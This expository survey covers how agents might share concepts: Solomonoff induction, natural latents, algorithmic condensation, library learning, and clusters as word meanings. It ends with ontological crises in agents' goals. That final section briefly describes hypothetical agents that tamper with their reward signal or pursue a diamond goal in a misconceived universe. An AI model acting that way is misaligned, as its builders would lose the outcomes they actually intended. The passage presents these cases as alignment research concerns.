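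Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff invented in the 1960s, uses programs to make predictions. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* describes it as Bayesian updating on a mixture of all computable probability distributions. In a simple version, every program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The agent discards programs whose output contradicts the data and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest.

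All of this depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. As *The Informational Cost of Structure* (2026) states, switching from one universal machine to another changes every complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. A 100-kilobyte interpreter is 800,000 bits, which is negligible for a large enough body of data but far too much for comparing two short hypotheses.

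Goodman's emeralds show why the choice of language matters. "All emeralds are green" is shorter in most languages, but "all emeralds are grue" is shorter in a language that has "grue" and "bleen" built in. No observation before time t changes the relative weights of the two hypotheses, so two Solomonoff inductors with different languages could examine a million emeralds before t and still predict different colours for the first one after it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) recounts the usual reply that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulates, but here they would converge only after t. Neth also argues that computable approximations to Solomonoff's method don't always converge.

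### Why the shortest program may contain no concepts

One way to look for an agent's concepts is to examine the shortest program for its data. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* treats the minimal description of a dataset as a well-structured world-model. In *Condensation*, however, Demski warns that the shortest program may be an "incomprehensible mess". The program is chosen only for its length, so a tidy program has no advantage over a tangled one that is equally short.

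*An introduction to modular induction* considers what happens when compression is the only aim, starting with still patterns in the Game of Life. The method is to search for the shortest file in a format that stores a pattern once and points to it wherever it recurs, including inside larger patterns. This could find the "beehive" and the "beehive with tail", which are common shapes in the game. But it detects only exact repeats, so it treats the four ways of attaching the tail as four unrelated patterns. It would fail on oak trees, because no two have the same arrangement of atoms.

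To allow for looser resemblance, the post gives each category a prototype P and charges for the differences between the prototype and each instance Iᵢ:

cost = K(P) + Σ K(Iᵢ | P) + a little for each instance's position.

The shortest solution has one category with one member, and both the prototype and the member are the entire world. A single program can do everything that separate programs for the prototype and instances can do, and can also share code among them. Splitting the program up can therefore only add length, apart from small constants.

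A commenter on the post replies that the shortest program would have to reuse subroutines, or it wouldn't be the shortest, so we would find something like concepts if we looked hard enough. This seems plausible for patterns that occur many times. But efficient code may also merge things we want to keep apart. For example, five days of weather can fit into eight bits with no bit belonging to any particular day. We therefore need a further condition on how the program divides into parts.

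### Natural latents without probabilities

Wentworth and Lorell propose such a condition in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024). In their example, the customer and the bartender in a foreign bar are both Solomonoff inductors. The customer points to someone else's unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender points to a drawing on the menu to check, the customer agrees, and the bartender brings the right drink. They have settled on the same category after pointing at two examples, which is far too little data for either to learn the other's categories from scratch.

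The data are strings x₁, …, xₙ, perhaps one for each drink in the room. The latent Λ is also a string, and a fixed machine prints each xᵢ from Λ and a further string φᵢ that contains the remaining details. The two conditions on a natural latent become:

- Mediation: Λ and all the φᵢ together are within ε bits of the shortest strings from which the machine can print every xᵢ.
- Redundancy: for each i separately, Λ and some string φ′ᵢ are together within ε′ bits of the shortest pair from which the machine can print xᵢ.

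For example, suppose four photographs share a template of 1,000 random bits, and each has 200 random bits of its own. Leaving out a few bits of overhead, these are the lengths for four choices of Λ:

| Λ | All four photographs | The most costly single photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 4,800 | 1,200 |
| The template | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| The template and the first photograph's details | 1,800 | 1,400 |
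| All four photographs | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Shortest possible | 1,800 | 1,200 |

Only the template reaches the minimum in both columns. The main theorem is again that a mediator determines anything redundant. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then

K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where x is all the data together. If the customer and the bartender each find a string that satisfies both conditions, a short program can therefore translate either string into the other.

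The proof has to show that we can recover Λ′ from any one photograph. By redundancy, Λ′ and φ′ᵢ together form a nearly shortest program for xᵢ, and a string has few such programs. Given a photograph, we could run every program of the right length, keep those that output the photograph, and specify the one we want by its place in the order they finish, which takes only a logarithmic number of bits. The search is infeasible in practice, since there are 2¹²⁰⁰ programs of 1,200 bits.

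The logarithmic term mostly covers the bits needed to record where one string ends and the next begins. Wentworth and Lorell don't calculate the constants that the O-notation leaves out. Numbering the strings can add an error of order n log n, so the theorem is more useful for a few detailed strings than for many short ones. If the two agents use different machines, the length of the interpreter that simulates one machine on the other is also added to ε and ε′, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a concept shorter than the interpreter.

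### From one kind of drink to several

To recover several categories, Wentworth and Lorell look for a way to divide the drinks into groups so that each group has its own natural latent and drinks in different groups share no information. Eight drinks might divide into {1, 2, 5, 7}, {3, 4} and {6, 8}, for example. If we draw a line between any two drinks that share information, each group is a set of connected drinks with no line to the others. If such a division exists, it is therefore unique, and by the main theorem, the latents within each group match. The bartender can then make a new drink by combining a group's latent with fresh random details, and the customer will recognise it.

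In reality, all drinks have something in common, such as being liquids in containers. Wentworth and Lorell answer that the agents compare drinks given everything else they both know, which removes whatever the categories share. A reviewer of the post wants more justification for this claim, and also thinks that real categories depend partly on what an agent values. For example, someone with an allergy has a reason to sort drinks by an ingredient that other customers ignore.

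The post has no rigorous example of a natural latent of this kind. The same reviewer tentatively suggests constructing one by feeding long random strings to a complicated program Λ and taking the outputs as the data. The template example has this form, but the construction can work only if every output reveals nearly all of Λ. Suppose the program contains a table of 1,024 random bits, uses the first ten bits of its input to choose one entry, and prints the input followed by that entry. Each output then reveals only one bit of the table, so Λ fails redundancy by about a thousand bits.

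As in the probabilistic theory, a natural latent cannot include information that only some of the strings share, such as a watermark on two of the four photographs. Condensation would give the watermark its own latent.

### Algorithmic condensation

In 2026, Jeremy Gillen described a version of condensation for strings. The observations are strings x₁, …, xₙ, and the model has latent strings y₁, …, yₘ and a machine that prints the observations from them. The machine also prints the contribution function, which lists the observations that each latent helps to produce. The first latent contributes to every observation.

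The model must also work with some latents removed. We can remove any latents as long as we keep every latent above those that remain, where one latent is above another if it contributes to all the same observations and more. The machine must still print every observation whose contributing latents are all present. It may overestimate which observations the missing latents contribute to, but it can't underestimate, so we can rely on its output for any observation it lists as unaffected.

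Gillen also gives a simpler version, which he calls somewhat flawed, in *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*. A top program can look up other strings in a list. To score a set of observations, we delete as many strings as possible while the program still prints those observations correctly, then add up the lengths of what is left. This total corresponds to the conditioned score. Each observation includes its location, so the program has to keep track of what it is printing even when other parts are missing.

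For a picture of two red squares on a black background, there is ideally a string for "red square", one for each particular square, one for the background colour, and a top program that ties them together. Printing one pixel of a square requires the top program, the "red square" string and the string for that square, which is a lot for one pixel. The same three strings print the whole square, so the score for the square is close to the minimum. The score for the whole picture, which needs every string, is also close to the minimum.

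### A random string with 70% ones

The simpler version handles very small pieces of information poorly. Suppose the data are 1,000 random bits, of which 700 are ones. The top program should record the 70%, and each bit should have a string for its own value. A bit that is 1 with probability 0.7 has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so a good code for all 1,000 needs only about 881 bits. But a string that distinguishes a one from a zero must be at least one bit long, so separate strings take up 1,000 bits, and recording the 70% saves nothing.

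The alternative is to encode the bits in groups. These are approximate costs, leaving out the top program:

| Arrangement | To print one bit | To print all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One string per bit, without the 70% | 1 | 1,000 |
| One string per 100 bits, using the 70% | 89 | 890 |
| One string for everything | 881 | 881 |
| What entropy would allow | 0.88 | 881 |

The scheme therefore has to either drop the regularity or get a bad score for small sets of observations. Neither option has the structure we wanted, even though the regularity in the data is about as simple as possible.

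Gillen describes a fix that he attributes to Eisenstat and says may be unfinished and unpublished. The top latent supplies a probability distribution over the other latents, and each of those adds −log₂ of its probability to the total description length, instead of its own length. If the top latent records that 70% of the bits are ones, each one adds 0.51 bits and each zero adds 1.74. The 700 ones and 300 zeros then take about 881 bits in total, and we can still look up each bit separately.

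This brings probabilities back, but nobody has to assume them in advance, because they are part of the description and the top latent has to be long enough to specify them. Gillen sees the repair as an extension of the simpler version, where the top program records the length of each string and so in effect gives equal probability to all strings of that length. He still finds the simpler version easier to use, since most useful concepts take up more than one bit.

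### When two sets of latent strings agree

For his agreement result, Gillen adapts the conditions for almost perfect, well-separated condensations. Reconstructing a latent takes more than a fixed fraction, rather than a fixed number, of the observations it contributes to, and can also use the latents above it. He proves two concrete cases instead of the general theorem.

The first case is a latent that needs nothing above it. Suppose Bob has a top latent, 1, and three others, 2, 3 and 4. We want to recover Alice's top latent from Bob's.

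1. Take the observations to which Bob's latent 2 doesn't contribute. Bob can print them from 1, 3 and 4, and there are enough of them to reconstruct Alice's top latent with an error of ε bits.
2. By the same argument, Bob's latents 1, 2 and 4 also determine it, and so do 1, 2 and 3.
3. The first two groups overlap in 1 and 4. By the Markov condition they are nearly independent given that overlap, so those two latents must determine it, at the cost of another ε. Combining this pair with the third group leaves only latent 1, for one more ε.

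The total error is 5ε plus the logarithmic terms.

The second case concerns a latent further down, which we can reconstruct only if we know the one above it. We first have to recover Alice's top latent from the observations, so each reconstruction adds 2ε of error. To be left with Bob's latents 1 and 2, we need two reconstructions and one merging step, so the total error is again 5ε. In larger models the error grows with the number of merging steps, which can be as high as the number of latents.

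According to Gillen, Eisenstat has a theorem that matches the latents one to one. Gillen suspects that it needs a further assumption, such as that every latent is necessary, and he hasn't worked through a full proof. The logarithmic errors accumulate because every step uses the chain rule. A commenter suggests defining the conditional complexity of x given y as K(x, y) − K(y), which makes the chain rule exact. The logarithmic error would then appear only once, when we translate the result back into program length.

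### Learning a library of subroutines

Programmers face a practical version of this problem when they decide which pieces of code to turn into reusable functions. DreamCoder, a system that Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes this decision automatically. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) gives its objective as

length of the library + Σ length of each program, given the library.

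DreamCoder alternates between two phases. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks using the current library. In the sleep phase, it looks for expressions that recur in the successful programs, and adds one to the library if this reduces the total length of the library and programs. If ten programs contain the same 20-symbol expression and each function call takes 3 symbols, storing the expression once reduces the total from 200 symbols to 20 + 10 × 3 = 50. If only one program used it, storing it would increase the total from 20 to 23.

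DreamCoder's objective has the same form as the prototype objective, which produced a single program for the entire world. DreamCoder gets usable parts because it considers only recurring expressions in a fixed language and keeps a separate program for each task. The result therefore depends largely on these restrictions, which the designer chooses along with the tasks and the initial functions.

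Later systems, several of them described in *VeriBase* (2026), search more efficiently or apply the idea to other domains. Stitch uses the existing programs to guide a top-down search for shared abstractions. LILO combines Stitch with automatic documentation of the functions and a language model that helps write the programs. DreamProver builds a library of lemmas for mathematical proofs. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* applies the method to descriptions of events, and reports recovering basic actions that the AI researcher Roger Schank had worked out by hand.

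*Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies learners who must form abstractions without knowing their future tasks. Compressing past programs isn't quite the right aim for them, since an expression that has occurred ten times may never occur again. The paper also describes an earlier finding that DreamCoder-style learning explains only part of how people reuse abstractions, and that researchers had to add other biases, such as a preference for efficient movement, to match people's behaviour. We can run library learning, but we have no theorem that two learners will end up with equivalent libraries.

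### What the algorithmic setting costs

With strings, Alice and Bob need the same data and similar machines, but not the same beliefs. This helps with the communication channel from the section on natural latents, where a small disagreement about probabilities gave Alice a million-bit latent and Bob an empty one. If the channel delivered a perfect copy, a very short program turns the input into the output, and both agents should put the message in Λ.

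The main drawback is that no algorithm can compute K(x) for every string x. We can show that a string is simple by finding a short program for it, but showing that no shorter program exists is much harder. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that any sound formal system has a limit above which it can't prove a lower bound on any string's complexity. Otherwise, a short program could search through all possible proofs for one showing that some string's complexity is over a billion bits, and print that string. The string would then have a short program, contradicting the proof. Mediation and redundancy require a latent to be within ε bits of the shortest description, which we therefore can't certify for sufficiently complex data.

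Assuming unlimited computation also makes the theory less realistic. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that both Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures make this assumption about the observer. A good pseudorandom generator can turn a 128-bit key into a gigabyte of output that looks like noise to any practical observer. The output's Kolmogorov complexity is still tiny, so a Solomonoff inductor would find a simple pattern where a real agent would find none.

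We could set a time limit on the programs, but the proofs of the agreement theorems may then fail, because they use the chain rule repeatedly. *Failure of Symmetry of Information for Randomized Computations* (Hu, Manor and Oliveira, 2026) shows that the chain rule fails for one measure that accounts for running time and allows randomized programs. Whether it holds for other time-bounded measures is closely related to open questions such as P versus NP. A practical version of the theorems would need a different argument or further assumptions.

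Someone also has to divide the data into strings. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents already see the same individual drinks, which they call their most egregious simplification. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts instead from a single string of experience and looks for parts that can each be recovered from the others, up to a logarithmic error. This requirement alone permits many odd divisions. For example, two random strings and their bitwise XOR satisfy it, because any two determine the third.

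*Abstraction as a generalization of algorithmic Markov condition* suggests comparing whole world-models instead of pieces of data. If the shortest joint description of two agents' models computes both using a common function, that function is a candidate for a shared concept. This method doesn't require first dividing the world into things such as drinks or strawberries. But the shortest joint description could lack a clear structure, and the shared function might then be no easier to recognise than the parts of any other short program.

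## Building objects, kinds and word meanings from latent variables

The sentence "The dog jumped behind the sofa" mentions two kinds of thing (dogs and sofas), an event (the jump), a relation ("behind") and one particular dog. The theories described so far provide latent variables, such as the bag that two coins came from or the template that four photographs share. To build the sentence's meaning from latent variables, we would need to say what makes an animal a dog, what makes this the same dog as a minute ago, and how "behind" can apply to objects the agent has never encountered. Most proposals for these steps are sketches, and only a few include calculations.

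### Kinds as clusters

One proposal is to treat a kind as a cluster. Each animal is a point in a space with an axis for each measurable feature, such as weight, ear length or the pitch of its voice. Dogs would form a dense patch in this space. The patch has parameters, such as the average and spread of each feature, and the kind "dog" consists of these shared parameters.

An animal's label (which cluster it belongs to) and the cluster's parameters can both be natural latents. The label is a natural latent over the animal's features if its face, fur and genome each reveal that it is a dog and are independent of one another once we know this. The parameters are a natural latent over large groups of dogs, since we can estimate them fairly precisely from any thousand dogs. A single dog wouldn't be enough, because it might be atypical, for example by having three legs. An agent can use a kind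 without knowing its parameters. The typical dog genome is one of these parameters and takes up about 1.2 gigabytes, but people talked about dogs long before anyone sequenced it.

We can treat the latents for "fir", "acacia" and "elm" as new variables, and a broader kind such as "tree" may be a natural latent over those. The collection of all individual trees has no natural latent, because two firs have more in common than a fir and an acacia. What all trees share can't account for the extra resemblance between the firs, and an acacia doesn't reveal what firs share.

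In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell test cluster labels on a classic data set, which gives the length and width of the sepals and petals of about 150 irises. They ran the same clustering program twice from different starting points and treated the two runs as Alice and Bob. These are the results in bits:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the label | 1.570 | 1.571 |
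| Uncertainty about the label given all four measurements | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Information lost by leaving out one measurement, summed over the four | 0.168 | 0.246 |
| Bound on the label's entropy given the other agent's label | 0.366 | 0.444 |
| Actual entropy given the other agent's label | 0.222 | 0.222 |

Each agent's bound is its own loss from leaving out measurements plus both agents' uncertainty about their labels. In practice, each label contains about 86% of the information in the other.

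The table omits the mediation error because it is exactly zero, but it is zero only because the program assumes that the measurements are independent within each cluster. Real measurements aren't, since irises of one species with long sepals also tend to have wide ones. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about new flowers. The predictions from the two runs differ slightly, and Wentworth and Lorell say they don't yet know how to include the difference in the bound.

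### Which features to compare

Defining "dog" by a cluster can look circular, because we need to know which animals are dogs to calculate the cluster's parameters, and we need the parameters to decide which animals are dogs. Clustering programs get around this by starting with a guess, then alternating between assigning animals to groups and recalculating the parameters. Suppose we want to sort six animals weighing 2, 4, 6, 20, 24 and 28 kg into two groups, and we start with a poor guess that the typical weights are 2 and 5 kg. Assigning each animal to the nearer weight puts only the lightest in the first group, and the averages become 2 and 16.4 kg. Reassigning the animals using these averages gives {2, 4, 6} and {20, 24, 28}, with averages of 4 and 24 kg, and further rounds change nothing.

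For these weights, every starting guess that puts at least one animal in each group leads to the same answer. Wentworth compares the procedure to solving two equations with two unknowns. The definition would be viciously circular only if both equations imposed the same condition. In harder cases there may be several solutions, but usually not many.

A critic of the cluster account accepts that we can find the groups this way but objects that we have only moved the circularity to the choice of features. An animal has endless features, and we think of comparing fur, barks and genomes because we already know what dogs are like. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, recount that Gärdenfors raised a similar worry about his own conceptual spaces, asking whether people could pick a space that makes their favourite properties count as natural.

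Wentworth's reply is to look for clusters that hardly depend on which features we choose. If we measure a wide variety of features, we should find the cluster of dogs whether we use their anatomy, their genomes or their behaviour. This is a version of the redundancy condition, and it rules out any cluster that exists only because of one peculiar axis.

More than one clustering can be stable, though. Suppose we record twenty features of each animal's body and twenty of the place where it lives, such as altitude and rainfall. Clustering on the first twenty will group the animals by species, clustering on the second twenty will group them by region, and both groupings will remain if we drop a few features. Someone must also supply the features. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents would need to match their features before matching their clusters, and hope that this regress ends with a shared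 sense of which parts of the world are close together in space and time.

### What a child can attach a word to

Wentworth and Lorell infer that people share such clusters mainly from how children learn words. An adult points at a cow and says "cow", and a toddler points at a different cow and asks "cow?" Children often need only a handful of examples, and sometimes just one.

A child could not learn a word from examples if the word could mean anything. Suppose the child's view of a scene contains a million bits. A rule that sorts scenes into "cow" and "not cow" must classify each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible scenes, so singling out one rule from all the possible ones takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ bits. Each yes-or-no example provides at most one bit, so the child would need far more examples than there are atoms in the observable universe. The child must therefore do most of the narrowing down of possible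 meanings before hearing the word. Singling out one of a million candidates takes about 20 bits, and one of a hundred takes about 7.

Pointing can provide more than one bit. If a child already has a hundred clusters that don't overlap, pointing at one cow picks out the right cluster immediately. But many kinds overlap. Scholz and Vosgerau discuss what philosophers call the qua problem, in which someone points at an echidna, but the animal is also a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate. If the word is equally likely to mean any of these four kinds, the learner needs another 2 bits, perhaps from seeing the speaker use the word for a second animal or refuse to.

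A commenter on *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* objects that the set of candidate meanings could be immense if speaker and learner have similar expectations. Someone from Earth who has to meet a friend somewhere in the galaxy needs to be told only "the moon", because both expect that to mean Earth's moon. The objection seems right, but it modifies the argument more than it refutes it. A meaning the learner gives a probability of 1 in 100 takes about 7 bits to single out, however many unlikely alternatives there are. We would then have to explain why people have such similar expectations.

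The same commenter suggests that language may be part of the explanation. An agent that only predicts its own perceptions could organise its world-model around its own point of view. People may describe the world in terms that don't depend on their own point of view because they have to talk to one another. If so, words help to create the candidates as well as label them. Wentworth replies that he hadn't considered this, and that it still makes sense to start with the concepts that people can translate.

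Treating a word's meaning as a cluster label also has problems. Wentworth and Lorell picture a listener who hears "the fox jumped" and updates on some variable having a certain value. But someone who shouts "Ball!" makes no claim that a listener could update on. The shout might mean that a ball is about to hit us or that we left one at the court. Some nouns also seem to refer to two things at once. In "the book weighs a kilo and is full of mistakes", the weight belongs to a physical copy and the mistakes belong to the text. Linguists call this copredication, and a single cluster of objects can't account for it.

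The words-as-classifiers model from computational linguistics is another way to connect words with perception. *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI* (2025) argues that this model could unite three approaches to meaning, based on logic, patterns of word use and perception. The counting argument applies here too, since no classifier could learn "cow" from a few examples unless its inputs already separated cows from most other things.

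### Objects that keep their shape

An agent needs individual objects before it can sort them into clusters. *16.3 Ontologies and Knowledge Sharing* describes individuals as something intelligent agents introduce to understand the world, so an account of ontologies has to explain how agents do this. Wentworth and Lorell's sketch starts with a simulation that tracks the position and orientation of every particle in a teacup.

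If we ignore vibration and bending, the particles always keep the same arrangement. We can therefore replace the full record with two parts:

- the geometry, which is where each particle is relative to one reference particle;
- the trajectory, which is how the reference particle moves and turns over time.

For 1,000 particles at 1,000 moments, the full record has 6 million numbers, with three for position and three for orientation per particle at each moment. The geometry and trajectory together have about 12,000.

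The cup's geometry and trajectory are both roughly natural latents, but over different observables. The geometry is a natural latent over snapshots of the cup at different times. It stays the same, so any snapshot reveals it, and if the cup moves randomly for long enough, nothing else in an early snapshot helps to predict a much later one. The trajectory is a natural latent over the particles. If we know the geometry, we can work out the whole cup's motion from one particle's path, and once we know that motion, the particles' paths give no further information about one another.

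Wentworth and Lorell then suggest that nouns for rigid objects refer to clusters of geometries and verbs to clusters of trajectories. "Teacup" would refer to a cluster of similar shapes, and "free fall" to a cluster of similar motions.

They list several gaps in the sketch. It doesn't specify which features of a shape or motion to compare when clustering. It also doesn't yet pick out separate objects. If the simulation contains two teacups, the definition gives a single geometry for both, because a snapshot reveals both shapes at once. Treating the world as particles is already a choice of ontology, though they think one could restate the argument in terms of regions of space.

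Animals are harder because they aren't rigid, and no single atom reveals that it belongs to a dog. A random 2% of the atoms usually would, so Wentworth has considered a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that samples of this size reveal the latent variable. The obvious version fails because a secret can be split so that any 2% of the pieces reveal it but a single piece reveals nothing. A latent variable encoded like this could meet the weaker condition without having the other properties he wants. Such a split requires each piece to have an enormous number of possible values, so he thinks limiting that number might solve the problem.

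### Objects that change their matter

Another approach defines an object by its boundary. The Markov blanket of some variables is a set of other variables that separates them from everything else. Write I for what is inside, B for the blanket and O for what is outside. The condition is that I and O are independent given B:

P(I, O | B) = P(I | B) · P(O | B).

In a row of five dominoes, each of which can fall only if the one before it does, the blanket of the third is the second and fourth. Once we know whether those two fell, the first and fifth give no more information about the third. For a physical object, the blanket is roughly its surface.

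A commenter on Wentworth's list of ontological foundations suggests using blankets to judge whether an object is still the same one after it moves, by comparing the predictions we can make across its boundary before and after. Suppose a doorbell rings 95% of the time when someone presses its button and never rings otherwise. If we move it to another door and find the same probabilities, we have some reason to call it the same doorbell.

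But a second doorbell of the same model would also pass this test. The commenter hopes to explain both how one object persists and how two objects can be instances of the same kind, and the test alone doesn't distinguish the two. We could add that an object must follow a continuous path, as the first doorbell did on its way to the second door. The test also works less well for objects that change, since a dog responds differently to the word "sit" once it has learned to sit.

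Rivers and flames raise another difficulty because their matter is always being replaced. A candle flame takes in wax vapour and oxygen and gives off hot gas, so it soon contains almost none of its original molecules. Comparing predictions helps, because the flame still flickers in a draught and goes out under a glass. But we have to find the boundary first. If our variables describe molecules, no fixed set of molecules can be the blanket, because each one soon leaves the flame. If the variables describe regions of space, the flame has a fairly stable blanket until somebody moves the candle. A river stays in place for longer, but its bed can shift over the years.

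*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* illustrates the problem with a glider, a pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. After 40 steps it has moved ten cells down and ten across, and it occupies none of its original cells. The cells are the game's only variables, yet the glider isn't a latent variable over any fixed set of them. The post describes the same problem for a dog, whose biological cells change in number and position, and for a mind that moves from neurons to a computer.

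One commenter suggests letting one variable determine which others to look at. If we know where the glider is, we know which cells to check for its shape. On an otherwise empty grid of 100 by 100 cells, stating the glider's location, its direction and which of its four shapes it currently has takes about 17 bits, while listing every cell takes 10,000. Another commenter suggests that we could find the glider without knowing what to look for by running the game for 1,000 steps and marking every cell that changed. This gives the glider's trail, and we could narrow down from there.

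The post itself looks for a more general method. Image-recognition networks often apply the same detector at every position in a picture, so they can recognise a dog wherever it stands. The post suggests extending this to changes other than position. An agent would transform new data in different ways until it found a familiar pattern, choosing the transformations based on what it expects the world to contain. For example, an agent that sees a dog should strongly expect four legs, allow for three and practically rule out twenty heads. The post gives no method for calculating such expectations, and ends with a question to readers about how to formalise the idea.

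### Properties and relations

Wentworth and Lorell give two accounts of kinds, which aren't equivalent. In the iris example, the natural latent is over the features of each flower, while in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* it is over whole drinks. In later notes on high-level structures, they suggest that the two accounts fit different parts of speech. Latents over objects would give nouns such as "mai tai", and latents over the features of one object would give the properties that adjectives describe. A car's colour is such a property, because any small patch of the paint reveals it.

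This explains the colour of one car but not the word "red", which has to apply to apples as well. The notes describe two ways to connect the colours of the two. One is to imagine a mixture, an object that has the car's features with some probability and the apple's features otherwise. A latent that stays natural however we weight the mixture is natural for the car and the apple separately, so we can compare its values for the two. The other is to look for patches on many objects that share one latent for redness.

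The notes end before Wentworth and Lorell choose between these. They also don't know which latents to find first. We might need to know that something is an apple before its colour counts as natural, or we might need to set colour aside before we can find the cluster of apples. Wentworth and Lorell expect adjectives to vary between minds more than nouns do, since colour and taste depend heavily on human senses.

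Relations raise a separate problem. Daniel C points out that we can understand "A is behind B" for objects we haven't conceived of yet. But a node in a Bayes net gets its role from its connections to the other nodes, so it has no defined relation to variables added later. "Behind" also has to remain the same concept whether it relates a cat to a sofa or a moon to a planet.

He proposes building units that include enough information to be interpreted separately from the rest of the world-model, and he calls such units relationally complete. Each unit is a pair of a function and a value, and its meaning is the set of inputs for which the function gives that value. Suppose an agent has three sensors that each read 0 or 1. The pair "number of 1s, two" then means that the readings are 110, 101 or 011. The value "two" would mean nothing without the function. We can use such pairs as inputs to further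 functions, and the results are also relationally complete, so an agent could build up many levels of concepts this way.

The construction assumes that sensory inputs already have a meaning. Alfred Harwood questions this, since two people can hear the same speech when only one of them knows the language. Daniel C assumes that nothing else in the world-model could help interpret the raw input, because the agent derives everything else from it. This may be enough for one agent, but two agents with different sensors would have different sets of inputs and would still need a way to match those inputs.

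### Connections that change with context

The commenter who proposed using Markov blankets also doubts that we could find human concepts by looking for fixed interfaces between the parts of a mind, because the connections between concepts change with context. For example, suppose an umbrella in the street is up with probability 0.9 when it rains and 0.1 when it is dry, while on the beach these probabilities are reversed. If rain is equally likely in both places, the weather and the umbrella share 0.53 bits of information in each. But if we pool equal numbers of observations from the two places, they share none, so an agent that learned a single connection from all its data would conclude that umbrellas are unrelated to the weather.

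A comment on *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* proposes adding variables that control how other variables relate. Here the controlling variable is the place. For each place, we can measure the KL divergence between the true distribution and a proposed diagram to find which diagram fits. This error changes gradually if the probabilities do. For example, if the probability that an umbrella is up fell from 0.9 to 0.6 in rain and rose from 0.1 to 0.4 in dry weather, the error from leaving out the connection would fall from 0.53 to 0.03 bits. Further variables could control the controlling ones, and so on.

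This answers the objection when we can list the contexts in advance. A fixed set of interfaces works for umbrellas as long as one of them takes location as an input. It is less clear what to do when the context brings in new objects, as with "behind", or when the controlling variable is unknown. The comment suggests treating concepts more like functions in a program, which can call other functions depending on the context, but it gives no method for learning them.

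### Orcs, money and laws

Even a concept that people learn easily and share widely may not correspond to anything in nature. Scholz and Vosgerau raise this objection to Gärdenfors, who requires natural concepts to be convex regions of a conceptual space but doesn't claim that convexity is enough. He and Igor Douven later added principles of cognitive economy, which favour concepts that are informative without being too numerous or complicated. Scholz and Vosgerau agree that these criteria can exclude contrived categories such as "cats or dogs". But they argue that "orc", "wizard" and "god" probably pass, because they are as easy to learn and use as "tiger". They conclude that the theory describes "cognitive sparseness", that is, which few of the many possible concepts suit our minds.

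Gärdenfors's defence is that people's concepts have adapted to reality, because people whose concepts didn't work would have died out. Scholz and Vosgerau reply that poor reasoning can also help a species survive, and that useful concepts can differ greatly from what physics describes, as our colour categories differ from the spectrum of light.

They don't discuss natural latents, but a similar argument seems to apply. If every story about orcs gives them the same basic traits and the stories otherwise vary independently, those traits are a natural latent over the stories. The translation theorem then guarantees that two readers can talk about orcs. It doesn't imply that orcs exist, since the latent helps predict what other stories contain but not what anyone will find in a forest. To distinguish "orc" from "tiger", we have to ask which observables each concept summarises.

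Money and laws fall somewhere in between, because they depend on what people believe but also affect how people act. Wentworth and Lorell argue that laws can still be natural latents. Police officers, courts and citizens mostly agree about what the law is, so an alien could work it out by studying any large group of them. To change the law, the alien would have to persuade many people to behave differently, rather than just classify their existing behaviour differently.

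Scholz and Vosgerau propose that natural concepts are the ones people discover by interacting with the world. For example, a zoologist may discover something unexpected about echidnas through fieldwork, but not about orcs.

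## Keeping goals meaningful when the ontology changes

An agent needs concepts to state its goals as well as to make predictions. Its ontology changes when it replaces its world-model with one built from different units, and its goals may then refer to things the new model doesn't contain. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. One of his examples is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a set temperature, where temperature depends on how the atoms there move. If the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't treat atoms as clearly defined objects, it can no longer tell whether it is succeeding.

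We could avoid the problem by stating the goal in terms of what the agent observes, since its sensors stay the same when its theories change. Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, has a goal of this kind. It combines Solomonoff induction with a rule for choosing actions, and maximises a reward signal that it observes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent usually care about the world itself, and an agent that only maximises a signal may tamper with that signal.

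### Diamonds and the discovery of the nucleus

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks how to specify an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given practically unlimited computing power. He chose diamond because its definition seems crisp. *Ontology identification* works through the example, measuring the amount of diamond by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

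Suppose programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei build this agent. In its world-model, each atom has a type, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds to. The agent's utility function, which scores each outcome, counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. Then the agent learns that atoms consist of nuclei and electrons. A person would probably decide that carbon had been "a nucleus with six protons" all along, but nothing in the utility function specifies this reinterpretation. *Ontology identification* calls the missing step utility rebinding and says that no candidate formula for it exists, though de Blanc's method, described below, is arguably one for very small models.

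The agent's behaviour after the discovery depends on which hypotheses it can consider. One version of the agent can consider only universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest hypothesis is that an enormous computer, itself built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the universe it thinks contains the computer, and its effect on our own universe is hard to predict.

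Letting the agent believe in quantum physics doesn't help if its utility function still counts only type-6 objects. Suppose it gives quantum universes a probability of 0.999999. They contain no type-6 objects, so every action has zero utility there. The agent therefore chooses its actions based only on the remaining one-in-a-million chance that the universe is classical.

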